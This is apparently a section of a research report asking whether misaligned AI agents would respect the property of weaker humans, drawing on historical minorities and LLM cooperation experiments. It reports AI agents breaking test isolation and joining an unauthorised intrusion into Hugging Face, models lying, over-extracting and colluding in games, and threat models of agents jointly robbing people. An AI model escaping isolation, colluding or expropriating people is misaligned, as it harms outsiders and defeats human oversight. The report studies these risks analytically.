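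## What human history shows about weaker groups

Throughout history, stronger groups could have robbed many weaker ones at little risk. Some of the weaker groups lost everything, while others kept their property for centuries among people who disliked them. These cases help show which protections have worked, although none of the groups faced opponents that could copy themselves or inspect one another's plans.

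### Groups that policed themselves

The standard example of community enforcement without a state is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who stayed at home had to send goods to an agent overseas, who could easily steal them. The economist Avner Greif studied the merchants' letters, which survived in the Geniza, a store of old documents in a Cairo synagogue. He argued that the merchants formed a closed coalition and refused to hire any agent who had cheated a member. Greif's explanation rests on close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records, according to *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein, 2008).

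Some economic historians doubt that the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples demonstrates it. They say the traders enforced agreements through the courts, and only some of the traders belonged to a web of trusted associates. Greif says in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that he refuted the claim about courts in 2008. He had found thousands of agency relations in the documents, but fewer than six court papers that might concern disputes with agents. He later complained in *The Maghribi traders* that his critics had cited a single legal case 13 times and described it in nine ways. So few court papers make it unlikely that lawsuits were common, but they don't prove that there was a coalition, because a merchant could also have avoided lawsuits by hiring only people he already trusted.

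Even if Greif is right, the boycott protected only members, because it did not require merchants to stop hiring an agent who had cheated an outsider. Edwards and Ogilvie say in their working paper that the Maghribis also did business with non-Maghribis, so something other than the coalition must have made those deals safe.

Villages provide better evidence that people can govern themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries that their users managed, some of them for centuries. She drew eight design principles from those that lasted. For example, the users watch one another or appoint monitors who answer to them. They also punish a first offence lightly and repeated or serious offences more heavily, which Ostrom called graduated sanctions. Offenders learn from a small first penalty that others are watching,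 and the penalty doesn't drive out someone who made an honest mistake.

Another of Ostrom's principles is that everyone must know who may use the resource. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced this rule kept half of the fines. An agreement of 1483 gave outsiders no rights in the common pasture, even if they bought land in the village. The villagers had good reason to exclude them, because a pasture open to everyone would soon have been bare. Misaligned agents could follow all eight of Ostrom's principles just as carefully while dividing among themselves the copper under a landowner's fields.

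### A minority that rulers taxed

Jews in medieval Europe were outsiders in most of the towns where they lived, so they needed a different kind of protection. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama describe how rulers invited Jews to settle and allowed them to lend money at interest, which the Church forbade Christians to do. Rulers taxed the lenders heavily and promised to protect them from violence in return. A ruler therefore had much the same reason to spare them as the monopolist in Thompson's model, who takes less than everything so he can keep collecting.

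Suppose a community of lenders pays its ruler 2 a year, and his annual discount factor is 0.9. The payments are worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to him, more than the 12 he could get by seizing everything today. Then the harvest fails and crowds threaten the lenders. A strong ruler with a 95% chance of keeping them safe still expects 19 from protecting them. A weak ruler with a 50% chance expects only 10, so he gains more by seizing their wealth before the crowds do.

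Anderson and colleagues tested this using temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and other evidence. Cold growing seasons damaged harvests, and rulers could not cause them. The data covered 936 cities between 1100 and 1800 and included 1,366 persecutions, 821 of them expulsions and the rest other major acts of violence. When the five-year average temperature fell by about a third of a degree Celsius, the chance of a persecution in the next five years rose from about 2% to between 3 and 3.5%. Excluding the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 reduced the effect by about half. Even a 2% risk every five years adds up to about a one-in-three chance over a century.

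Cold weather had about twice as much effect on the persecution of Jews in regions with weak states. For example, the French crown let Jews return in 1315 on condition that they act as moneylenders and fiscal agents. Disastrous harvests followed until 1321. In 1320 a popular movement known as the Pastoureaux, or Shepherds' Crusade, attacked royal castles in the north and then Jewish communities across the south. The king protected the Jews where he could, but crowds massacred them where his authority was weak. The historian David Nirenberg, whom Anderson and colleagues cite, argues that the attackers knew the crown was taxing Christians indirectly through the lenders. The lenders' usefulness to the king made them a target for his opponents. People who paid one AI agent for protection could likewise become targets for a rival that wanted to weaken that agent.

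Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that Jews were safer in places where rulers faced more constraints or where property rights in capital were more secure. This may be because those rules served people strong enough to insist on them. Their safety seemed to depend instead on whether the state could put down unrest.

The link between cold weather and persecution disappeared after about 1600. By then, states were stronger and markets could move food more easily, but many Jewish communities had also moved east, and prejudice may have weakened. The evidence for the link is also weaker when the data are yearly instead of five-yearly, because the estimate with the strictest controls is then smaller and no longer statistically significant.

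A strong, secure ruler protected people better than a weak one did, but only if they were worth taxing. An AI agent that protected landowners for their taxes might abandon them during a power shortage, when it would have the fewest resources to spare for their defense and would most want their property.

### Trade that nobody could copy or seize

Moneylenders were vulnerable because a ruler could seize their wealth and other people could learn to lend. Muslim traders in the ports of medieval South Asia offered something harder to seize or copy. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha, 2013) explains their safety with a model of two groups, one of which can leave town more easily than the other. In each period, people choose whether to stay, produce goods or attack someone. If both groups sell the same thing, a strong local who attacks a weak newcomer gains the newcomer's property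 and also removes a competitor. If they sell different things, driving the newcomers away makes what they supply more expensive.

Jha concludes that peace lasts only if the two groups sell different things, the other group cannot copy or seize whatever makes the minority useful, and the minority shares the gains. If the minority doesn't share them, its profits will tempt people to attack in a bad year.

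Muslim traders met these conditions for nearly a thousand years. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims couldn't enter. Hindus couldn't steal the traders' network of contacts or build a market of that size themselves. Any Muslim could join the trade fairly easily, so competition among Muslims passed some of the gains on to Hindus. A Muslim cleric writing in 1528 found it remarkable that the rulers of the Malabar coast avoided oppressing Muslims, who made up less than a tenth of the population.

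The effects seem to have lasted long after Europeans ended Muslim dominance of the trade. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the medieval ports had a Hindu–Muslim riot, compared with about 40% of other towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which usually goes with more violence. A closer comparison is with towns that had natural harbours but never became medieval ports, and 17% of those had a riot. That gap is much smaller, though it comes from only 53 towns. When Jha controls for geography and history, medieval ports are around 25 percentage points less likely to have had a riot.

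The history of these trading communities is probably the best historical support for the hope that people could stay safe after losing their bargaining power. But the communities were still useful after they lost the shipping trade. In the port of Surat, the Bohras, a community of Muslim traders, specialised in goods such as hardware that higher-caste Hindus tended to avoid selling. They also paid for clinics that treated everyone, and helped people of other faiths after disasters.

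Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, has a similar share of Muslims, at about 13%. Its Hindu and Muslim craftsmen had competed for the same patrons, and its religious groups lived apart behind gates they barred at night. Riots in Ahmadabad in 2002 killed more than 324 people. A newspaper later called Surat an "oasis of peace" during the riots.

In some ports, Hindus who sailed overseas lost their caste, which kept them from copying the Muslims' trade. A similar custom among AI agents would forbid them to do jobs that people depend on, but misaligned agents would have no obvious reason to adopt it. Without such a custom, machines could copy people's work, and the agents could seize people's land.

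### Small states between strong ones

Countries are in some ways a closer match for independent AI agents than traders are, because no world government stops a strong country from taking over a weak one. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) examines which countries disappeared. The most vulnerable were *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and become stronger, and neither can trust the other's promise to leave it alone.

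Suppose a small country lies between two rivals. If one takes it alone, that rival gains 2 and the other loses 4. If both invade, they fight over it and each loses 1. If neither invades, nothing changes.

| | B stays out | B invades |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A invades** | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both neighbours invade, and the small country is destroyed because they can't cooperate. But cooperation between neighbours can be just as dangerous to a small country. Russia, Prussia and Austria eliminated Poland as a state between 1772 and 1795 by agreeing how to divide it.

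In Fazal's data, a state's power was only loosely related to its survival, and many weak states survived. But states that lay between two rivals were less likely to survive. The data are therefore encouraging for weaker parties in general, but less so for people whose land lies between two rival agents' data centres.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal's *State Death* attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States imposed on others. According to Fazal, the last attempt to conquer another internationally recognised country outright before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Her essay *The Return of Conquest?* calls the invasion of Ukraine the gravest test of the norm since the Second World War. In E-IR's *Interview*, after Russia took Crimea, she had already said that Russia was chipping away at the norm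 and suggested that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO.

The timing alone doesn't show that the norm saved weak states, since nuclear weapons also arrived in 1945. If it did, that was because a very powerful state supported it. The norm also protects recognised countries only from each other. A government that robs a minority inside its own borders doesn't break it, so a similar norm among AI agents could keep each agent's territory safe while every agent robbed the people living there.

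### Conquest by a much stronger society

Guive Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. On the podcast AXRP, he added that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. He also said the Mongols planned to kill the population of China and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them.

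Daniel Filan replied that conquest often meant at least slavery, as it sometimes did under the Romans. Assadi thought this wasn't typical even of the Romans, who didn't take most of the land in Gaul or enslave everyone there.

Assadi's examples suggest that conquerors spare people who are useful to them. He thinks the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because this made the country easier to run. Ruling through existing princes probably helped the British in a similar way, but we can't infer much from that about how safe peasants' land was. Yelü Chucai's argument worked because Chinese farmers could produce more for the Mongols than pasture would. If machines could farm the land better than the farmers, the same calculation would favour the original plan to remove the farmers.

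The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because they lost their land after doing much of what the stronger side had asked. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Indian tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need perhaps 10% of their land. The United States would get the rest in return for ploughs and training. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale that was economically rational but not necessarily just, and says he is no expert on the period. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and an American-style government, but white settlers moved onto their land anyway. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, but no one with enough power enforced the ruling. The federal government then forced most of the Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma.

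Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even for selfish Americans, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States, which made later wars more expensive. Filan took it as a sign that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. Both points support the idea that robbery sets a precedent, but the precedent seems not to have extended to settlers. Georgia gave out Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners relied on their new titles without fearing that the state would treat them like the Cherokees.

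The case also counts against Assadi's view that the degree of expropriation depends on the gap in sophistication between two societies. By his own account, the Cherokees had narrowed that gap. The settlers wanted their land and didn't need their labour.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which total expropriation made sense for the conquerors. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and he says its people had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived, though scholars dispute some of this. The Tasmanians had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony on another island, where most died. On AXRP, Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", but he also mentions a surviving community descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

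Assadi blames the outcome on the size of the gap and the lack of a shared system of property. Filan pointed out that the gap between AIs and people will presumably become that large too. Assadi agreed, but he expects AIs and people to have shared a property system for a long time by then. Good relations in the Indian ports lasted for centuries, which supports his view somewhat. But the Cherokees' experience suggests that shared agreements can fail within a generation when the stronger side wants the land.

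Assadi also uses the history behind Martin Niemöller's poem "First they came", in which a bystander stays silent until it is his turn. Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The persecution did spread, as Assadi's argument predicts, but Niemöller did not act on the fear of being next until the danger had reached his own church, which was too late for the people already targeted. AI agents might foresee such a danger sooner, but they might also be better at working out that it would never reach them.

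### Animals

No human society was as far ahead of another as people are of animals, so some writers consider animals a better guide to how AIs would treat people. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that the few legal protections animals have follow human values and tastes. People protect pets and some ecosystems, but they did not recognize any property rights for dodos.

Those tastes can be arbitrary. Many people eat pigs but would never eat a dog. Filan pointed out that animals can understand something like "don't kill me", even if they can't understand property, and that people still don't grant them that protection. An agent that developed a similar fondness for people might keep some of them comfortable, but they couldn't make it continue if its tastes changed.

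Assadi replied that people want pigs for their bodies, which make unusually good food. An AI that wanted raw materials would gain very little from human bodies, since most of the matter people control is outside their bodies. That makes people a less attractive target than pigs, but it doesn't protect the farms or power supply that people need to live.

Sloths may therefore be a closer comparison than pigs. As Filan and Assadi discussed, people cut down the forests where sloths live, though hardly anyone wants to harm a sloth. Assadi explained that sloths can't negotiate for a reservation. People can, but only if they have something to bargain with. According to AXRP's notes to the transcript, four of the six sloth species are doing fine. They survive mostly because people haven't wanted all of the forest yet, and because some people like sloths. Misaligned agents wouldn't care about landowners,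 so landowners could hope only that the agents didn't want all of the land yet.

### How AI agents differ from people

Most of the strong groups in these cases felt some compassion for the weak, and misaligned agents would have little or none, so history may make weaker parties look safer than they would be. But such agents would probably lack hatred too. Prejudice helped to turn hungry crowds against Jews, which made it harder for kings to protect them, and Assadi notes that wars of extermination often involve an irrational ideology. An indifferent agent would be less cruel than people when it had nothing to gain, so it wouldn't drive out taxpayers at a loss to itself. But it would be more willing to rob them for profit, so a landowner whose field is worth more than her taxes would be worse off under such an agent than under people.

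Human groups also have similar natural abilities to one another. A weaker society can often learn the stronger one's methods, as the Cherokees did, or make occupation hard to sustain, as many insurgencies have done. People may find both much harder against AIs that think faster than they do. Human examples become less reassuring as the gap in abilities grows.

Conquerors have often depended on local help because there were too few of them to govern alone. The Mongols, for example, were few compared with the huge population they ruled, so they left much of the work of government to others. A human population growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, but if AI agents could double their numbers every month, a thousand would become a million in ten months. They could then fill every post in a conquered territory without local help, which would make people less safe. Copying may also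 help less capable AIs a little, because a hidden copy could survive an attack, but it wouldn't restore their lost property.

Mortality has mixed effects on how the powerful treat the weak. Everyone has been a child, and most people expect to be frail one day, so a rule that protects the helpless protects almost everybody at some point. An agent that can keep upgrading itself may never need such a rule. But death also makes rulers impatient. If the king in the earlier example had a 5% chance of dying each year and didn't care about his heirs, his discount factor would fall from 0.9 to 0.855. The community's payments would then be worth about 13.8 to him, barely more than the 12 he could seize. An agent that doesn't age would still value them at 20. A ruler's long life therefore helps weaker groups only if they have something to pay with.

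Whether the stronger group needed the weaker group's labour probably explains more of these cases than any other difference. Chinese farmers, Jewish moneylenders and Muslim traders supplied something that stronger people wanted. The Cherokees and the Tasmanians had land that settlers wanted and could work without them. The set of cases is small and uneven, and it leaves out the prisoners and retirees whom some societies protect. Still, if AI agents no longer needed human labour, the fate of the Cherokees would be a better guide to what human landowners could expect than the survival of India's royal houses.

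People also can't read one another's minds, while AI agents might be able to inspect each other. This could help a buffer state, because two neighbours that could verify each other's promise to stay out might both keep it. But inspection would also let them divide the country without fear of a double-cross. They would divide it if occupying half would benefit each of them overall, and stay out if it would make them both worse off.

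## Experiments with AI agents

AI agents can play the same games as the people in the laboratory experiments, thousands of times. The agents in these experiments are language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Researchers explain the rules of a game in a prompt and ask the model for a decision. These models are far weaker than the agents in the economy described at the start of this report, and their developers trained them to help people. But researchers can also tell a model to care only about its own points, which makes it a rough stand-in for a misaligned agent.

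### Ranking the mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this instruction and compared several ways of making them cooperate. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025. The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game with a common pot, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can keep the proceeds, and a pricing game in which each player gains by undercutting the other. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions.

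In a single round with no mechanism, the newer models nearly always cheated. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in the following ways:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
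- **Mediation:** A player can hand its decision to a mediator, whose plan all the players know in advance.
- **Contract:** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

A good mediator for the opening game would keep the promise on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and break it on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, because an agent whose partner refuses still gets at least 1. A good contract might make an agent that breaks its promise transfer 3 to the other agent. An agent that breaks its promise while the other keeps it would then get 2 instead of 5, so both would keep their promises.

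The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, they all voted, and the game used the winner. The table ranks the mechanisms by how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone cheats to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Share of the gain achieved | Share after selection | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
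| **Contract** | 80% | 100% | Someone to enforce the payments |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% | A trusted mediator |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% | None |
| **Reputation** | 32% | not measured | Someone to keep honest records |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 23% | not measured | Someone to keep honest records |
| **None** | 7% | 2% | None |

Mechanisms ranked next to each other have overlapping margins of error, so the exact order is uncertain, but contracts outperformed repetition by more than the margins of error. The two most effective mechanisms both depend on a third party that the players can't cheat. The experiment's software provided one, but misaligned agents would have to build it, for instance as a treaty AI.

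Reputation did much worse than theory suggests. Kandori's labels work only if agents can distinguish a partner that cheated an honest agent from one that punished a cheat. The fuller records gave the models the information to do this, but the models cooperated slightly less when they had these records. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Agents that handle reputation this badly would struggle to sustain community enforcement, although better models may learn to use the records.

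The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which the models that scored best became more common. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost universal, because models that didn't cooperate scored lower. The pressure that causes competitive erosion can therefore strengthen an agreement if breaking it is unprofitable.

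Most of the models seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons, because the justifications they wrote were usually based on their own payoff or on what the other players would do in equilibrium. This is some evidence that misaligned agents could keep agreements with one another. It shouldn't reassure landowners, since nobody outside the games had anything at stake. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use such mechanisms to collude against others.

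### Paying to punish

None of these mechanisms requires an agent to give up points just to hurt a wrongdoer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do that. It adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people gradually moved to the group with sanctions.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60% and the members shared it equally. Agents in the group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the punished agent.

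The researchers ran the game five times for most models, but only once for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting, because those runs were expensive. They used the models between January and March 2025, so all of them are now old. The last five rows of the table show *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
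|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but the phrase "become free-riders" in the paper's subtitle describes only some of them. The two o1 models often gave little or nothing, while o3-mini at its lower settings kept giving about half of its tokens no matter what happened.

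The models that cooperated rarely used punishment. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model preferred rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards are a weak incentive in this game. If all seven agents are in the same group, one that contributes its 20 tokens gets only 4.6 of them back through the pot, so it gains 15.4 by contributing nothing. The others can cancel that gain with six tokens of punishment, but they need 16 tokens of rewards to make contributing worthwhile. They also have to pay the rewards in every round, even if everyone contributes, just as an agent that only rewards others would have to pay every potential robber to protect a landowner.

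Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically make models more cooperative. The newer models in *CoopEval* cheated in single rounds whether or not they were reasoning models, so the earlier difference between the two kinds may have been temporary. The instructions may also matter, since *CoopEval* told its models to maximise their own points, whereas the earlier experiment gave its models no goal. Models such as Llama may have cooperated out of a habit acquired in training, which a misaligned agent may lack.

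Small models used punishment even less effectively. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Groups of four played ten rounds of a contribution game, with 24 groups in each condition. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it raises them by about 12 tokens when people play.

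One reason may be that several of the models punished the wrong agents. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Teo treats this pattern as tentative because it changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as zero, so the amount of punishment is uncertain.

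The agents didn't retaliate. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next. This removes the danger of revenge, but it also means an agent could punish or exploit another without risking retaliation, and the grim trigger depends on that risk.

The study's title refers to a theory that sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses without a strategy, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that each model picks a level that suits the type of game and then stays there. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was open-ended than when it was fixed, as the folk theorem would suggest. Yet it generally kept contributing when the prompt announced the final round, so it didn't reason backwards from the end. Teo notes that stronger models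 in another study did cheat in the last round. The failure to retaliate could likewise disappear in stronger models. In *CoopEval*, when a partner had just cheated, models refused to cooperate with it 80 to 100% of the time, although this is easier than paying to punish.

### One agent above the rest

The players in these games all have the same powers, but in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player more powers than the others. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent earned a third of every dollar it took and a quarter of every dollar left in the pool.

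In the basic game, all four agents could take up to $30 a round. In a second version, a "boss" had the same limit but moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that was left. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

The experiment covered eleven models from 2024 to 2026, with five runs of each version. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for the six models in the main results.

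| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o3** | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A selfish king should preserve the pool, because it earns more that way over the whole game. Suppose the other agents each take $15, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, and the pool grows back to $120. It can therefore earn 20 every round, or 240 over the game. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. By the logic of Thompson's monopolist, even a king with a discount factor of only 0.2 should take just $15.

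Many of the kings took far too much anyway. GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others had left, and its pool collapsed in the first round. Most of the models understood that restraint paid more in the long run. When Borah asked them to choose between grabbing the most at once and a sustainable strategy, the six models answered correctly 92 to 96% of the time. The subjects may be partly to blame, since they seem to have overused the pool too, and a king has less reason to preserve a pool that others are about to exhaust.

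In the surviving runs that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o and o3 behaved like the patient ruler in the theory. They took little at first and then a large share in the final round, when there was no future income to protect. So an encompassing interest can restrain an AI agent, but these experiments suggest that weaker parties shouldn't count on it, because an agent may not show restraint even if it understands the benefits.

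Lack of skill can also leave an agent open to exploitation. In one game in *When Agents Lie* (2026), five agents share a restaurant bill, and each can announce whether it will order a cheap or an expensive meal before it chooses. When a single Llama model played with four GPT models or four Claude models, the majority announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while Llama ordered the cheap meal. Llama averaged 0.82 points to the GPT models' 2.37, and 0.02 to the Claude models' 2.62.

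A Claude model among GPT models got 2.00, the same as everyone else, because all of them ordered expensive meals. Llama could also have secured 2.00 by ordering the expensive meal, so it fell below its guaranteed minimum through its own mistake. A landowner's guaranteed minimum, by contrast, may be 0 even if she never makes a mistake. But less capable AIs could lose a lot through bad deals even if no one robbed them. *When Agents Lie* cautions that the size of this effect depends on the game.

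### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents took part in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how the tests worked. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives these figures, citing OpenAI and an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

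About 500 agents therefore didn't take part in the intrusion. They didn't necessarily disapprove of it, since some may have been busy with other tasks. Törnberg doesn't say whether any agent objected or reported the others.

The incident at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can already cooperate on a large scale without anyone setting up an institution for them. The agents shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions, and this cooperation helped them harm an outsider. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite laboratory research from 2024 in which language models also developed social norms through repeated interaction.

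A plot involving many agents may still not leak, because agents with similar training may all make the same decision about whether to report it.

### A market with an automatic enforcer

Agents can also harm outsiders by doing exactly what their owners want. For example, an AI told to maximise a company's profit may collude with a competitor. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of three reasons for governing agents from outside instead of relying on their training. The others are that models can acquire goals their developers didn't intend, and that they may ignore safety rules that get in the way of those goals.

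In *Institutional AI*, the same group (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a simulated market where two AI-run firms sold the same two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its competitor, and in every round it chose how much of each to produce. The firms could collude without talking, by each leaving one good to the other.

In the earlier study that this experiment builds on, firms earn more by dividing the market than by competing. Each firm makes one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms together sell Q units of a good, its price is 100 − Q/2. If they compete for both goods, each earns about 1,444 a round and buyers pay about 63 a unit. If each firm sells only the good it makes for 40 and sets the most profitable quantity, it earns 1,800 a round and buyers pay 70.

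The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, the firms were free to do as they liked. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program enforced the ban using a public file called a *governance graph*, which lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change from one status to another. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. It can regain a better status by behaving well or waiting for a sanction to expire.

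Each rule in the file specifies whom it covers, what they must do, what evidence triggers it and what happens then. For example, firms must choose their quantities independently, and an active firm that breaks this rule receives a warning. One part of the program, the Oracle, checks the public sales figures for signs of collusion, and another, the Controller, applies the penalty. The Controller can make only the changes that the file lists, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit. The firms can still choose any quantity, so the rules work only through incentives.

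The penalties follow the same deterrence condition as punishment by peers or police. If colluding earns a firm an extra 356 a round and the Oracle catches it half the time, the firm must expect to lose at least 711 when caught to be deterred. The penalties start with a warning, like the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived villages.

The group ran each set of rules 90 times with three models from 2025, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including markets where the two firms used different models. It rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). With no rules, the average rating was 3.1, and half of the runs showed severe collusion. The written ban made no reliable difference. With enforcement, the average fell to 1.8, and 5.6% of the runs showed severe collusion.

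Of these experiments, this one comes closest to protecting outsiders, because its rules exist for the buyers, who have no moves in the game. But the ratings measure how the firms divided the market, and buyers don't always lose when firms divide a market. In the earlier study, the firms often settled on a split of roughly 80 units to 5. If they split each good that way, the price would have been 57.50, lower than under competition. The drop in the rating therefore doesn't prove that buyers paid less.

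The enforcer's job was also easy because the firms couldn't hide their sales, refuse to pay, attack the Controller or bribe it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues show that selfish agents respond to a penalty they can't escape, which supports the basic assumption behind every kind of enforcement. They don't show that powerful agents would submit to such an enforcer, or that agents indifferent to buyers would set one up to protect the buyers.

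### Seven principles for AI institutions

Törnberg asks what rules a whole population of agents should live under. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to AI agents that do scientific research:

1. **Reciprocal contributions:** Agents that benefit from a shared resource must help to maintain it. For example, an agent would have to review other papers before it could publish its own.
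2. **Accountable authority:** Those who make decisions must record their reasons, and others must be able to appeal to someone independent.
3. **Separate functions:** Different bodies should do jobs that call for different standards. Whether a paper is sound is one question, and whether it deserves attention is another.
4. **Independent judgement:** Reviewers should come from different operators and, if possible, use different models. They should also record their views before seeing anyone else's.
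5. **Criticism and correction:** Agents should earn rewards for finding errors, and a published result should stay open to revision.
6. **Human direction:** People set the goals and decide which risks are acceptable, while agents choose how to do the work.
7. **Learning:** The institution should test its rules, watch for unintended effects and change what doesn't work.

These are proposals, and Törnberg stresses that rules borrowed from human institutions may not work for AI. He has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles. He also suggests comparing matched groups of agents under different rules.

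Some of the principles would help against problems that powerful agents pose, such as a flaw that all the judges share. Because agents can be copied or replaced, Törnberg also wants to hold the people or organisations that operate them responsible. Like existing law, this wouldn't work against a misaligned agent that no person or organisation controls.

The first principle could even hurt weaker parties. If access to the courts or the power grid depended on contributing to them, a landowner with nothing to contribute could lose both. She would then depend on the sixth principle, which describes how people can use their authority over the agents. But that principle assumes people already have this authority, and it doesn't explain why agents strong enough to ignore people would accept it.

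### A test of whether the strong protect the weak

None of these experiments tests whether several strong agents would protect a weak one that can't retaliate. In the punishment games, every player can contribute and punish. Borah's king has no equals who could restrain it, and the subjects can't punish it or form a coalition. The firms in the simulated market obey an enforcer they didn't create.

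Such a test could use the repeated game described earlier, with A, B and the landowner C, who produces 1 unit a round and can't defend it. The prompts would tell A and B to maximise their own points, and each could give up points to punish the other. The simplest measure would be how often C keeps the unit.

A more revealing measure would compare how much A gives up to punish B for robbing C with how much it gives up to punish B for cheating A. If A punishes B only for cheating A, the agents' rules protect only A and B. The experiment should also record whether A and B start robbing C together once they can talk to each other or read each other's plans.

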